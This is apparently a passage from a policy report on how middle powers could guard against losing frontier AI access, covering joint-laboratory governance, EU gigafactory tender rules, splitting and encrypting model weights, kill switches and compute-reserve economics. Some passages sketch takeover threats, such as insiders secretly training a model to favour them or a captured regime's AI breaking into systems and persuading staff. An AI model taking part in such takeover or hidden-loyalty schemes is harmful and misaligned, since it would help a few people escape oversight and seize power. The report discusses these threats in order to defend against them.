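An outside power might find it easier to win over one member than to attack the laboratory. Leicht imagines the US offering a close ally, such as Britain, huge investments in data centres and a broad exemption from export controls. The US could also threaten to withdraw military protection. The ally might then leave the coalition, but it could do more damage if it stayed and voted against important decisions, passed the weights to the outside power, or repeatedly found reasons to close the site on its territory.

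Rules that stop one member from dominating can make this problem worse. If every decision had to be unanimous, an outside power could block any of them by winning over one country. CERN requires unanimity to admit new members and amend its convention, which is reasonable for rare decisions but would be very risky for dismissing a director or moving the weights out of a threatened site. Under the capped two-thirds rule, an outside power would have to win over two of the four members to block a decision, but without the cap, the largest member alone would be enough.

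A member's departure can also upset the balance between the others. Under Intelsat's interim rules, a member could withdraw on three months' notice. It had to pay what it owed and contribute to the future costs of existing contracts, and the remaining members normally absorbed its quota in proportion to their own. If a member with 20 per cent left the four-country laboratory on those terms, the largest member's share would rise from 45 to 56 per cent, enough to win every simple-majority vote alone. Even if only the smallest member left, that share would rise to 53 per cent. An outside power could therefore hand control to the largest member by bribing another member to leave. Leaving the departed member's votes unused would prevent this, if the number of votes needed to win stayed the same.

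Leaving a CERN programme takes longer, because a country's withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following financial year. The country must therefore give at least 12 months' notice, and sometimes nearly 24. The members can also set a minimum period of participation. In an AI laboratory, up to two more years of contributions would cover a good part of the chips' useful life. But CERN's rule on unpaid contributions would be too lenient, because a member can keep its vote until it owes more than the contributions for the current and previous years combined.

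Leicht suggests that members should commit most of their money, talent and access to infrastructure at the start, in a form that a defector can't take back. Members that left too early would also lose their initial investment. An outside power would then have to offer a larger bribe to cover the defector's losses. This approach works much better for money than for buildings, because a defector that hosts a data centre still has the machines on its territory. It may therefore be wise to put fewer machines in the countries most exposed to American or Chinese pressure.

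Locking in contributions can also hurt a country that has good reason to withdraw. Iran's 1974 loan took 17 years to settle fully, and a member country of a shared AI laboratory might similarly want its money back because a captured host had shut it out. The founders would therefore need to make withdrawal difficult for a country that had accepted a better offer and easy for one that had lost access. They would also need to decide in advance who would judge which had happened. An independent tribunal could do this if the members trusted it and it worked quickly.

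### Leaders who escape their governments

The laboratory's director and senior engineers could take over the facility without sending in police or winning a vote. They could keep a private copy of the weights, give themselves secret access to the most capable model, or train it to favour them. The governments might not notice for months, especially if AI agents did most of the work and few human employees could see what was happening.

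The existing proposals give the leaders a lot of freedom. Abecassis and colleagues would let managers run the partnership while member states oversee them. Leicht wants a very powerful group of founders and no government involvement in the technical work. His project czars would depend on the laboratory for much of their information, and he wants them to be people who already believe in the project. Choosing believers should help keep the project funded, but it is a poor way to select inspectors.

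*Thoughts on AGI and world government* points out that governments could forcibly take control of a company that becomes too powerful, whereas a government-led project doesn't face the same constraint. Other countries might threaten war or withhold parts needed for chipmaking, but these threats become weaker if most of those countries belong to the project. This objection is less serious for a laboratory run only by middle powers, because the US and China would remain outside it. However, the laboratory's members might not want either country to intervene.

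The members therefore need their own technical knowledge. Eurodif's partners had no access to the enrichment technology, and Arms Control Today notes that this could make it hard for them to judge decisions such as investments in new equipment. Intelsat kept a closer watch on Comsat, which had to submit its annual programmes and budgets to the governing committee, get approval for contracts above $500,000, and give the members' representatives the information they needed to do their jobs. The members also nominated technicians who helped assess the designs.

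An AI laboratory could do something similar by letting engineers from each member country inspect the training code, the data and the record of who had copied the weights. Few governments employ people who could do this well, so most would have to hire some before the laboratory opened. The inspectors would also learn a lot that would be useful to a thief, and adding inspectors would increase the number of people who could be bribed.

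The members also need to be able to remove the director. At CERN, the director-general serves a fixed term, and two-thirds of the member states can dismiss them earlier. The ban on taking instructions from governments protects the staff from the host, but it also prevents a single worried government from ordering an engineer to stop a suspicious training run. The members have to act together, and the convention requires them to meet only once a year. An AI laboratory would need a council that could meet within hours and security staff outside the director's control who could lock accounts immediately. Even then, a director with the support of the largest member would be safe from dismissal under a two-thirds rule that didn't cap each member's share of the vote.

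### Copies, keys and theft

Abecassis and colleagues think a multinational laboratory would share its technology more widely than a single state would, because its members' different strategic interests would make "blanket withholding" harder to sustain. This is plausible if the members decide by voting, but much less convincing if the host has already seized the machines, since the host then needs no one's agreement. The members' interests also have to differ on the specific decision being made. Iran was one of several national owners of Eurodif, but the others were all Western European countries, and Iran was under Western sanctions when it asked for its uranium.

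Giving every member a complete copy of the weights would be a better guarantee. The laboratory could send the copies as soon as it finished training a model, before any dispute began. Neither the host nor a majority of the members could then withhold that version. Each member would need enough chips at home to run the model and staff who had practised running it.

The disadvantage of keeping copies of the weights at several sites is that thieves would have more places to attack. If they had a 5 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights from any one site, and the risks were independent, keeping complete copies at five sites would raise the annual chance of at least one theft to about 23 per cent. The real risk could be higher or lower, because some sites would have better security than others and a flaw in shared software might expose all of them at once. Forethought acknowledges that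 involving more countries could make information security harder. One reader who commented on an online copy of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* suspected that a multinational project might be unable to stop the technology from spreading.

Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and dividing them between the founding members, if technically feasible. At least two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. If there were five sites and any three were enough to decrypt the weights, the thieves in the example would have to succeed at three sites, and their chance of success would fall to about 0.1 per cent. They might still steal the weights from a site that was running the model, because the chips there need to use them.

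Divided weights would be much less useful in a cut-off, however, because a country that urgently needed the model would have to persuade enough of the others to unlock it. Among Forethought's nine founders, any four could refuse and deny the model to the other five. Giving each member a complete copy would prevent this, but it would remove the protection that divided weights offer against a member that would misuse the model.

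A laboratory could use both methods. It could give every member complete copies of its older, less dangerous models, which would be enough for many hospitals and ministries, and divide the weights of any model that could do serious damage if misused. Losing a complete copy would then matter less, particularly if comparable open-weight models were already available.

Forethought also wants every data centre to have kill switches that the leaders of all the founding countries can use, so a host that seized the machines couldn't run them. If any one leader could use the switches alone, a government bribed by an outside power could shut down the whole laboratory. Requiring several leaders to agree might give the host time to disconnect the switches.

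Most of these protections cause delays. Abecassis and colleagues concede that compute concentrated in one place would still perform marginally better than compute spread across distant sites. Slow decisions could be a greater disadvantage. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, it would grow by about 30 per cent in the 60 days that Intelsat's members had to wait before the lower threshold applied.

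A laboratory that is already behind would fall further behind if its members voted on every experiment. They would do better to reserve the strict rules for a short list of decisions: who may copy the weights, who controls the administrators' accounts, what aims a model is trained to follow, and whether the director stays. Managers could then buy chips and start ordinary training runs without asking anyone.

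## Whether the programmes were designed with capture in mind

The EU created its gigafactory programme mainly to make Europe more competitive and less dependent on foreign technology. Its rules are fairly strict about who may lead and operate a facility, but much weaker on what would happen if a foreign government withheld chips. Neither the regulation's article on gigafactories nor the tender's main conditions mention a takeover of a leading AI state. Canada's strategy names withdrawal by a foreign government as a danger, and Leicht's proposal goes furthest in planning for American pressure.

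A programme's stated aims are a poor guide to how it would work in a crisis. Ministers can call a data centre "sovereign" without changing who controls it. Ownership tests and contractual rights to computing time are a better guide because courts can enforce them. It is also hard to interpret a programme's failure to mention capture, since officials may have confidential emergency plans, and a government that wants to buy American chips has good reasons not to discuss the possibility of a coup in Washington publicly.

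### The dangers in the EU's texts

Most of the reasons the Council of the EU gave in its January 2026 regulation concern competitiveness and research, though it also mentions foreign dependence. EuroHPC JU is supposed to use a European supply chain "as far as possible" to limit disruptions and dependencies, while still using the best components. Those two aims conflict for AI chips because the best ones are American, and the phrase "as far as possible" allows EuroHPC JU to buy them.

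The July tender goes further on foreign interference. EuroHPC JU defines sovereignty as the EU's ability to master key technologies and keep autonomous control of the facility, and it wants each gigafactory shielded from foreign laws that reach into Europe. DW (2026) similarly described the tender as a way to boost the EU's "computing independence".

However, the drafting is inconsistent. One passage protects operational data from the courts, security services and export restrictions of "ineligible third countries", a group that excludes the United States. Other passages cover all non-EU law, so the gap may not matter much in practice.

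Rules against dependence can also help in a cut-off or after a capture, even if nobody wrote them for that purpose. A facility with European staff, for example, can keep running after an American operator is ordered to leave.

### Who may join a consortium

Article 12b(3) of the amended EuroHPC regulation governs which companies from outside the programme may help build and run a gigafactory. Companies established in EuroHPC's 38 participating states, some of which are outside the EU, may join. The call can also admit companies from specified countries associated with EU research and digital programmes, and from other countries whose involvement doesn't conflict with the EU's security and defence interests. Officials must restrict or exclude companies from outside the participating states if their involvement would be contrary to the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security.

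The restrictions have two exceptions. In principle, they don't apply to companies from a country that has signed a gigafactory cooperation agreement, or "a similar agreement", with the EU. The call may also admit companies from other countries if they meet requirements that protect European security and classified information.

The Council defined a cooperation agreement narrowly, as one in which EuroHPC JU and another country decide whose companies may join a consortium and use the machines. In the tender, EuroHPC JU accepts much broader arrangements as cooperation agreements, including digital partnerships, trade and technology councils, and Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative. It also admits companies from any OECD member, including the US, so American companies qualify without any special agreement.

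This test doesn't depend on how a government behaves. If Washington cut Europe off, or a small group captured the US government, the United States would still be an OECD member, and its companies would remain eligible until European officials decided otherwise.

The rules are stricter for the coordinator, the company that leads the consortium. It must be established in the EU and under European control, and EuroHPC JU interprets control broadly. A foreign company could count as controlling the coordinator through a veto right, influence over the board, or commercial and financial links, even if it owned less than half of the shares.

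The company that hosts and operates the site faces a weaker eligibility test, because it only has to be established in a member state. An American cloud company's Irish subsidiary would pass, although its parent still has to obey American orders. Evaluators would probably score such a bid poorly on protection against foreign law. The tender also requires the host's or coordinator's own staff to do critical work, such as system administration and disaster recovery, inside the EU. That would help if the American parent tried to withdraw, since the people with the passwords would be in Europe, but they would still work for the subsidiary.

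### The exemption for anchor customers

A consortium can also sell capacity to large foreign cloud companies as anchor customers. These companies may run their share of the machines independently and sell services to their own users. EuroHPC JU writes on one page of the tender that these services "may not be" subject to the sovereignty conditions, and on another that they are not subject to those conditions or to the rules on keeping data in the EU.

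The exemption covers the customer's services, while the coordinator or host keeps control of the building, the network and the machines. Suppose an American cloud company rents half of a large gigafactory's first 40,000 H100 equivalents, and the US government then orders it to stop serving European governments. The public buyers would keep their own computing hours. The cloud company's European government customers would lose their service, and some of the chips they had been using might sit idle in a European building. Those chips would make a good emergency reserve if governments had a right to use them, but the tender's main conditions don't give them that right.

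One safeguard still applies to anchor customers. The consortium must screen the end users of the whole facility, including those who rent through a foreign cloud company. A public governance body of officials from the Commission and the funding states must approve access agreements with foreign entities that raise security concerns. This screening can keep hostile users off the machines, but it doesn't require an American company to continue serving European customers such as hospitals.

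### The case for stricter tests, and the case against

European AI companies had asked for tougher rules before the call opened. The European AI Forum sent a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 companies, *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process*, dated 2 March 2026. The forum's members are national associations, including Germany's KI Bundesverband, whose name appears at the foot of the letter.

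The forum wanted evaluators to assess whether a consortium would be structurally dependent on a large foreign cloud company. Any consortium that such a company dominated or controlled would be ineligible. The forum also wanted EuroHPC JU to reserve capacity for European users, with priority for start-ups, small companies and research institutions. Foreign users would need prior approval, granted only when their access clearly served European strategic interests. Without these rules, the forum argued, Europe would spend billions reinforcing the dependence it was trying to escape.

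The forum's members would benefit commercially from reserved capacity, which is a reason for some caution. Their argument is still good for anyone who wants a reserve, because a dominant foreign partner could withdraw its engineers, software and payments all at once.

The July tender meets these demands only in part. In January, the Council had already required a European-controlled coordinator and prior approval for worrying access agreements. EuroHPC JU added a broad definition of control, but it applied the ownership test to the coordinator instead of the whole consortium and opened the facilities to a "global user base".

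There is a serious case for admitting foreign companies. EuroHPC JU says the EU market might not fully supply what a consortium needs to build and run a gigafactory. It also expects specialised cloud companies to help facilities open sooner and become profitable, especially in the first phase. A gigafactory that opens late or goes bankrupt offers no protection. An American company that earns money from European data centres also has a reason to lobby against a cut-off.

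That last benefit is the least reliable. Leicht argues that economic incentives don't truly bind the current US administration, and they might matter even less to a group that had seized power. A reasonable compromise would be to admit foreign anchor customers but cap their share of the chips and lower the cap each year. The tender currently lets each bidder set its own timetable for finding more European customers.

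### Emergencies and interrupted chip supplies

The tender's main conditions give governments no right to recall commercial capacity in an emergency. The closest provision is the best-efforts promise of a large block of chips for exceptionally heavy work, subject to the operator's agreement. The detailed contract could still include a recall right, but EuroHPC JU's summary of it for bidders in *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026) doesn't mention one.

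Governments would have more freedom with the hours they had already bought. According to the same summary, they could reallocate or resell them, so a ministry could pass its time to a hospital. Under the regulation, EuroHPC JU's governing board can write special access rules for strategic and security projects within the EU's share. The board could use that power to decide in advance which emergency services come first. So far, the regulation guarantees scheduling priority only to EU-funded research and innovation projects.

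The tender's requirements are much more specific for a power cut than for a chip embargo. Bidders have to describe batteries and generators that could run the site for about 48 to 72 hours without the grid. They must also list the spare parts they will keep on site, to show that the power supply is reliable. For accelerators, EuroHPC JU asks for a long-term plan to manage supply risks, but it doesn't require a minimum stock or a plan for running without new chips. A bid needs only half of the points for supply-chain security to stay in the competition.

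The regulation does let EuroHPC JU negotiate framework contracts for essential parts, such as advanced AI chips, and gigafactory consortia may buy through them. A joint order could include spares for every facility, which would be cheaper than asking each consortium to guess how many it needs. But the provision does not require EuroHPC JU to arrange this.

Other conditions would make an embargo harder to manage. In the June summary, EuroHPC JU told bidders that they would have to use their chips exclusively for their own gigafactory and could not transfer them without permission. A facility with spare chips would therefore need approval before giving any to another. European officials could grant it quickly, but American export rules might also apply.

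The same summary would require consortia that buy American chips to comply with "any restrictions imposed by the USA" on how they use them, in line with the EU's 2025 trade statement with the US. The slides were preliminary and had no legal force. But if the final contract includes this obligation, it will be in tension with the demand for immunity from foreign law, because if the US government barred a group of users, the operator's European contract would require it to obey. The condition may be necessary to get the chips. After a capture, though, European officials would have to suspend it before an operator could safely ignore an order from the new regime.

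### Takeover by an owner or a host state

The regulation protects more strongly against a corporate takeover. The public governance body must approve a change in a gigafactory's ultimate ownership, a major financial restructuring, the relocation of critical assets outside the EU, or a significant change in the facility's strategic purpose. A foreign investor therefore couldn't buy control of a facility and legally move its machines abroad without that approval.

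Protection against the host state is weaker. According to the June summary, the Commission and each national contracting authority would appoint one representative to the governance body. If the host state were the only country funding a facility, it would choose one of the body's two members. The Council left the body's working arrangements to the contract for each facility. Disputes under the contract would go to the EU's courts, which are a good safeguard if the host government obeys their rulings, but a captured government could ignore them and keep the building.

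### Canada and South Korea

Canada's June 2026 strategy is more explicit about the danger of a cut-off. To guard against it, the planned public supercomputer must be located and governed in Canada. This would protect its users from a government's order to a foreign operator, and would do so equally well if that government had been captured.

The rule doesn't cover the private data centres that would hold most of the planned compute. It also doesn't secure the imported chips that both the supercomputer and those data centres would need.

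South Korea's competition to develop domestic models aims to reduce dependence on foreign model developers. The government seems to have enforced that aim when it eliminated Naver's team. Few other programmes with a general aim of independence have removed a major participant to uphold it. However, the requirement for independence doesn't extend to chips, and the teams still train their models on Nvidia's.

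### The proposals for a joint laboratory

The Centre for Future Generations designed its laboratory mainly to produce trustworthy AI. Its proposed rules on releasing weights and sharing votes would mainly limit misuse. They would do less to protect members if the host state seized the machines or the American government refused to sell the chips.

The Blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues lists being cut off as one of the dangers of foreign dependence. But it leaves the founders to decide the members, legal form and licence terms, so it doesn't yet contain any enforceable rule.

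Leicht wrote "The Moonshot" a few days after the June order and assumed that Washington might oppose the project. He thought the US government hadn't seriously considered the effects of the Fable shutdown on its allies. That makes the risk harder to manage, because a country can lose access without doing anything to provoke it.

Leicht's answers include the "coercion shield" against a chip ban and early contributions that a defector couldn't take back. Other countries could pay for access without receiving full voting rights, which would give Washington fewer voting members to win over. He would also spread the laboratory across several cities, partly to reduce the risk of relying on one jurisdiction.

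Some of this might work after a capture. A regime that wanted to keep expanding its computing capacity would still need Dutch chipmaking machines, even if it didn't care about voters. But the shield would lose much of its domestic support, because Nvidia would have much less influence over a regime that could threaten its executives. The regime might also already have enough chips to wait out the dispute.

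Leicht warns that the owners of frontier systems may become as powerful as any nation, which is close to the problem of capture. But he doesn't discuss a takeover of the US government or explain how the coalition would stop its own founders from using the laboratory to gain power.

### The texts compared

The table shows what each text is mainly meant to prevent, its most relevant rule or mechanism, and what would remain exposed. The joint laboratories listed are proposals that no government has adopted.

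| Programme or proposal | Date | Main dangers named | Rule or mechanism | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactory regulation | January 2026 | Weak competitiveness, foreign dependence | Limits on consortium members; European-controlled coordinator; public approval of ownership changes | Wide exceptions for partner countries; seizure by a host state |
| EU gigafactory tender | July 2026 | Foreign interference, supply disruption | Critical work done in the EU; screening of users; score for supply security | No emergency recall in the main conditions; no required chip stock; anchor customers' services exempt |
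| Canada's AI strategy | June 2026, before the US order | Withdrawal by a foreign government | Canadian site and governance for the public supercomputer | Imported chips; mostly private compute |
| South Korea's model competition | From August 2025 | Dependence on foreign models | Evaluators can count foreign components against a team | Imported chips |
| Centre for Future Generations | 2024–2025 | Untrustworthy AI | Shared voting; release of weights according to risk | Imported chips; seizure by a host state |
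| Abecassis and colleagues | November 2025 | Dependence, including a cut-off; weakness | Joint models, probably licensed to members | Imported chips; terms still to be agreed |
| Leicht | June 2026, after the US order | American pressure, defection by members | Coercion shield; contributions that members can't take back | Takeover by the laboratory's founders |

None of these mechanisms is aimed specifically at the capture of a dominant power. Canada's governance rule and Leicht's shield would probably help most, because neither depends entirely on the US government's good faith.

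### Changes since the June cut-off

The gigafactories are the best test of whether the June order changed anyone's plans, because EuroHPC JU published documents about them shortly after the order and again in late July. The slides from its information session on 16 June, four days after the order, already called for facilities immune from foreign interference, and the July tender uses much the same language. That part of the tender is therefore unlikely to be a response to the loss of Fable and Mythos.

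The law behind the programme hadn't changed by then either. In the tender, EuroHPC JU still cited the January regulation as the latest amendment. Between June and July, EuroHPC JU slightly widened the list of eligible countries by adding those with a strategic partnership on semiconductors. When it extended a deadline on 5 November, it told bidders that the extension did not affect the content of the call documents.

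EuroHPC JU will have another opportunity to add emergency terms in the further contracts it plans to sign with each consortium for the second phase, after 2027. Those contracts will set their own conditions and services, so EuroHPC JU could use them to buy a right to recall commercial capacity or to pay for a stock of spare accelerators. An operator would charge for either, but it would have a strong reason to negotiate because up to €800 million of EU money per large facility depends on the contracts.

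## What a smaller reserve could do, and what it costs

A government that could recall chips in an emergency could use them to run existing models, though not to train a frontier model. That would be enough for much of what hospitals and ministries do, because tasks like summarizing a patient's notes or translating a letter don't require the best model.

Cyber defence is more demanding. Woodward and Rogoyski think a model behind the frontier could still sort through security logs, write rules for detecting intruders, review code and help decide which patches to install first. That would help, because even AI-run attacks have so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. It would help much less against an attacker with a model like Mythos, which can find flaws nobody knew about.

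### How many people a gigafactory could serve

In early 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published measurements from its online service. Over 24 hours, an average of about 1,800 chips handled all its users' requests and produced 168 billion tokens of output, or about 1,070 tokens per chip per second. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market and which calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. An H100 should therefore do at least as well with a model of the same size.

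Suppose a public employee asks 50 questions a day and each answer takes 1,000 tokens. If 15 per cent of the questions come in the busiest hour, each employee needs about 2 tokens a second during that hour. A chip that produces 1,000 tokens a second can serve about 480 such employees.

A larger model would serve fewer users. Kimi K3 has about four times as many weights as DeepSeek's model, so its assumed speed in the table is a quarter of that model's. The last column shows how many AI agents could use Kimi K3 continuously, for example to watch hospital networks for intruders, if each needed 50 tokens a second.

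| Compute available | H100 equivalents | Users with DeepSeek's 2025 model | Users with Kimi K3 | Constant agents with Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A whole large gigafactory at its full minimum size | 100,000 | 48 million | 12 million | 500,000 |
| The public's share of it, at the 34% ceiling | 34,000 | 16 million | 4 million | 170,000 |
| The public's share in the first phase, if it is one-sixth | 6,700 | 3.2 million | 800,000 | 34,000 |

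With DeepSeek's model, a whole gigafactory could serve about as many people as live in Spain. The public's share in the first phase could serve far fewer, only 80,000 if Kimi K3 reasoned at length and used ten times as many tokens per answer. All the countries that had bought time on the machine would have to share that capacity. DeepSeek's engineers had tuned their software very carefully, so a new public operator would probably do worse at first.

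A country can have a fallback without a gigafactory. The developer of Kimi K3 recommends running the model on at least 64 linked accelerators. Sixty-four Blackwell chips would cost about €2 million at the price in the Centre for Future Generations' plan, excluding networking, buildings and staff. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national inference reserve for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars.

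### Adapting models and keeping teams together

Compute below the frontier is also enough to adapt an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on examples from one language or field. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this costs less than $10 million per model.

The best data for adapting a model, such as patients' records, is often confidential. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI site, describes a French and British project on federated learning, in which several computing centres train one model together while each keeps its own data. Hospitals in different countries could adapt a shared medical model this way without sending their records abroad.

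This work would also keep skilled people employed. Switzerland's engineers learned a lot by fixing faults in their own machine, and a government that only rents finished services has nobody with that experience. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that evaluating models and maintaining the necessary skills would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. They also want security-critical services to practise switching to the fallback regularly. These preparations cost much less than the chips, and without them the chips may be of little use when the fallback is needed.

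### Bargaining with a fallback

A fallback can be useful even if nobody switches to it. If American models are worth €10 billion a year to a country, and its own reserve could provide €6 billion of that, losing access would cost the country €4 billion a year instead of €10 billion. It therefore has less reason to accept harsh terms. Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, makes the general point in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026) that bargaining power depends on outside options. Even Leicht, who thinks a second-best developer is the wrong answer to a cut-off, concedes that such developers weaken American companies' leverage a little.

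But the other side has to believe the fallback would work. A public test in which several hospitals ran on it for a week would be more convincing than an announcement of how many chips a country had ordered.

Building a reserve might also harm members' relations with the United States. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) discusses a draft State Department letter about the American-led Pax Silica initiative. According to the draft, members can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". This wording seems to be aimed at a Chinese organisation, but it doesn't name China, and Washington could also apply it to a joint European and Asian reserve. Nobody outside the department knows whether it sent the letter.

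### Would it matter after a capture?

All this assumes that the other government wants to bargain. A captured state with much stronger AI might use force instead, and there are good arguments on both sides about whether a modest reserve would then make any difference.

The reserve would matter least in what *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) calls "Chokepoint World", where frontier AI improves quickly, developers learn to stop others from copying it, and the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives keeps growing. Leicht expects the leaders' AI agents to widen the gap further by speeding up their research. If a small group captured the United States in that world, the group's AI systems might break into the reserve's computers, design weapons nobody else could counter, or persuade the reserve's staff to help. A reserve of a hundred thousand chips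 running last year's open-weight model wouldn't prevent any of this.

The opposite answer depends on timing. A group that had just seized power would need a while to turn better AI into control over other countries, and during that time a country with working hospitals, ministries and factories would have less reason to give in. It also wouldn't have to run its government on models that might secretly serve the new regime. Forethought suggests that middle powers should keep as much economic and military leverage as they can during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, and then use it to ensure that superintelligent AI refuses to help the US or China disempower them. Keeping that leverage might be enough by itself. Securing the restriction on superintelligent AI would have to happen before a capture, since a regime that wanted to dominate other countries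 would be unlikely to agree to it afterwards.

The reserve would probably matter if the gap was about a year and the regime was still fighting opposition at home. If the gap was much larger, it would help only when combined with other things the regime needed or feared, such as Dutch chipmaking machines or French nuclear weapons.

### The insurance calculation

A reserve pays for itself if

p × q × loss avoided > cost

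where p is the chance that the event happens and q is the chance that the reserve works when it does. All the inputs below are illustrative, and nobody has a good way to estimate p.

Suppose the chance of a capture is 1 per cent a year. Over ten years that adds up to about 9.6 per cent. Suppose also that q is 0.3 and the reserve costs €30 billion, roughly the total investment that the EU expects in its gigafactories. The reserve then breaks even if it would avoid a loss of

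€30 billion ÷ (0.096 × 0.3) ≈ €1 trillion

That is between 5 and 6 per cent of the EU's annual GDP. A long capture could easily cost Europe more than that, but the reserve's benefit is only the part of the loss it prevents.

q depends on several things going right. For example, there might be an 80 per cent chance that enough chips keep working, a 75 per cent chance that the government can get hold of them, and a 50 per cent chance that the staff and a suitable model are ready. Multiplying these gives a q of 0.3.

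Dependence on American chips lowers the chance that enough chips keep working in exactly the situation the reserve is for. Brookings gives the example of Noetra, a Japanese company whose planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips would remain exposed to American jurisdiction. Even after working perfectly for ten years, the cluster might wear out if a regime in Washington stopped all deliveries. If a long embargo cut the chance that enough chips keep working from 80 to 25 per cent, q would fall to about 0.09.

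| Illustrative case | p over ten years | q | Cost | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 9.6% | 0.3 | €30bn | €1 trillion |
| Long chip embargo | 9.6% | 0.09 | €30bn | €3.3 trillion |
| Capture ten times less likely | 1% | 0.3 | €30bn | €10 trillion |
| Small inference reserve | 9.6% | 0.3 | €300m | €10 billion |

The small reserve looks like a bargain, but it would prevent much less of the loss. The large one looks better if people use it in normal times. If researchers and companies got €24 billion of value from the machines, the insurance would cost only €6 billion and break even at about €210 billion.

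Raising q can be cheaper than buying a bigger reserve. With €1 trillion at stake, each percentage point added to q is worth almost €1 billion. Brookings suggests that middle powers jointly buy and store advanced accelerators, which go out of date in storage but don't wear out. Spares for a tenth of the EU's seven gigafactories at their minimum size would cost about €780 million at the Centre for Future Generations' price, so they would be worth buying if they raised q from 0.30 to 0.31.

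Using this formula for permanent dictatorship is risky. If the loss is large enough, even a tiny p can justify any expense, including a badly designed reserve. The same loss would also justify spending the money on a policy that worked better, so comparing the reserve with other policies matters more than the break-even figure.

### Access agreements and mutual dependence

Countries could try to make losing American AI less likely instead of preparing for the loss. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht argues that shared values and strategic logic haven't held alliances together, and that hard leverage and mutual dependency would be more reliable. A later essay, "Alliance Engine", applies this to industry. According to a critical summary in Caffarra's *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (October 2026), Leicht wants governments to encourage joint ventures between European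 manufacturers and American AI developers. The Americans would supply the models, and the Europeans would supply the factories, industrial data and expertise. Both sides would earn money from the ventures and lose that income if either withdrew.

This would cost taxpayers far less than a frontier laboratory, and Europe would get the best models while the arrangement lasted. Winter-Levy and colleagues also find that controlling a chokepoint in the supply chain is valuable in almost every future they consider.

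Caffarra thinks the plan would destroy the leverage it relies on. Once a factory has built its processes around one company's model and data centres, it can't easily leave, and the supplier can raise its price. Long-term contracts won't prevent this, because circumstances change and such contracts are almost never enforceable. Caffarra compares this to Europe's experience with app stores and search engines, whose owners also needed other businesses at first and later dictated terms to them. Caffarra therefore thinks Europe should build its own AI infrastructure.

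Caffarra is probably too pessimistic about contracts, since companies do keep many long-term agreements. But the June cut-off supports the main worry. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that governments and institutions in 15 partner countries would get access to Mythos, and those promises didn't protect them. The European infrastructure Caffarra proposes would also be vulnerable, because it would still use American chips.

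Chatham House finds that aligning with a superpower can be the most rational choice for a country with acute security threats or little technical capacity, although such a country has few options if the superpower's priorities change. Richer countries can usefully combine an agreement with a reserve, because the agreement makes a cut-off less likely and the reserve helps them negotiate good terms. The most useful clause would put a copy of the model weights in a data centre that the country controls, since a promise of continued service is much easier to break.

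A coalition could also try bargaining before it paid for a laboratory. *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht's $500 billion plan, proposes that middle powers pool their existing leverage to negotiate for frontier access. If the coalition could not hold together, its members would find that out without spending the $500 billion.

### Putting adoption first

Others think governments worry too much about who builds AI and too little about using it. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary by three guest authors, argues that models near the frontier are good enough for most work in manufacturing, health care and shipping. It recommends that Britain and Canada buy AI systems together, agree on common standards, test military AI in joint war games and exchange skilled staff. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, also see adoption as the race in which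 middle powers can compete and even lead.

The economic case for adopting imported models is strong, because a hospital that uses one to treat more patients benefits this year, while a public laboratory might take several years to produce anything useful. Adoption also teaches people how to manage AI systems, which they would need to know in an emergency.

But adoption increases the damage from a cut-off. A ministry that uses AI only for translation can manage without it, but one that has replaced half its caseworkers can't quickly hire them back. This raises the potential loss in the insurance formula, so a country that followed RUSI's advice would have more reason to pay for a reserve. Joint buyers could reduce the problem by requiring suppliers to make their systems work with more than one model, which would be fairly cheap to demand at the start and very expensive to add later.

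### A layered strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend spreading the money over several kinds of protection. Important organisations would have at least two independent suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and an open-weight model running domestically as a fallback. Governments would negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies before any future restriction. They would also keep paying for ordinary cyber security, which Woodward and Rogoyski think almost certainly buys a country with limited resources more protection today than training a model would.

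The whole package might cost a medium-sized country a few hundred million dollars at first and tens of millions a year afterwards, so it is affordable without a coalition. It also doesn't depend on any single forecast. The fallback gets better if open-weight models keep improving, and the country still has its agreements and basic defences if they don't.

Leicht's objection to followers applies here too, because cheaper measures won't replace the best models if defence comes to depend on those models. The Chinese supplier is also doubtful insurance for a hospital or a power grid, since it brings in a second foreign government and the US government may not tolerate it. These weaknesses are serious in a long capture, but for a cut-off lasting weeks or months, the layered strategy offers much more protection per euro than a large public machine.

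### Inspectors before laboratories

Some campaigners want to put off any joint laboratory until countries have agreed on limits for AI and set up an agency to enforce them. Their model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which issues nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites. They argue that AI safety suffers mainly from weak enforcement rather than a shortage of research, and that another laboratory two or three generations behind the leaders would do little about that. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have also called for a body modelled on the IAEA.

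Inspectors could make a capture less likely, for example by checking who can secretly change a frontier model's training. In the insurance example, a reserve with a q of 0.3 prevents 30 per cent of the avoidable loss on average. An inspection agency that reduced the chance of a capture by 30 per cent would do as much good and would probably cost far less than €30 billion.

However, an inspection agency needs the consent of the countries it inspects. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon four years later. A group that had captured the US or China could also expel inspectors. The expulsion would be a valuable warning, but it wouldn't give anyone else a working model. Middle powers also can't create an effective agency unless the US and China agree, whereas they can start storing weights and training staff whenever they like. It makes more sense to wait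 for the agency before building a frontier laboratory, which could add to the dangers that inspectors are supposed to control.

### Whether another laboratory would make AI more dangerous

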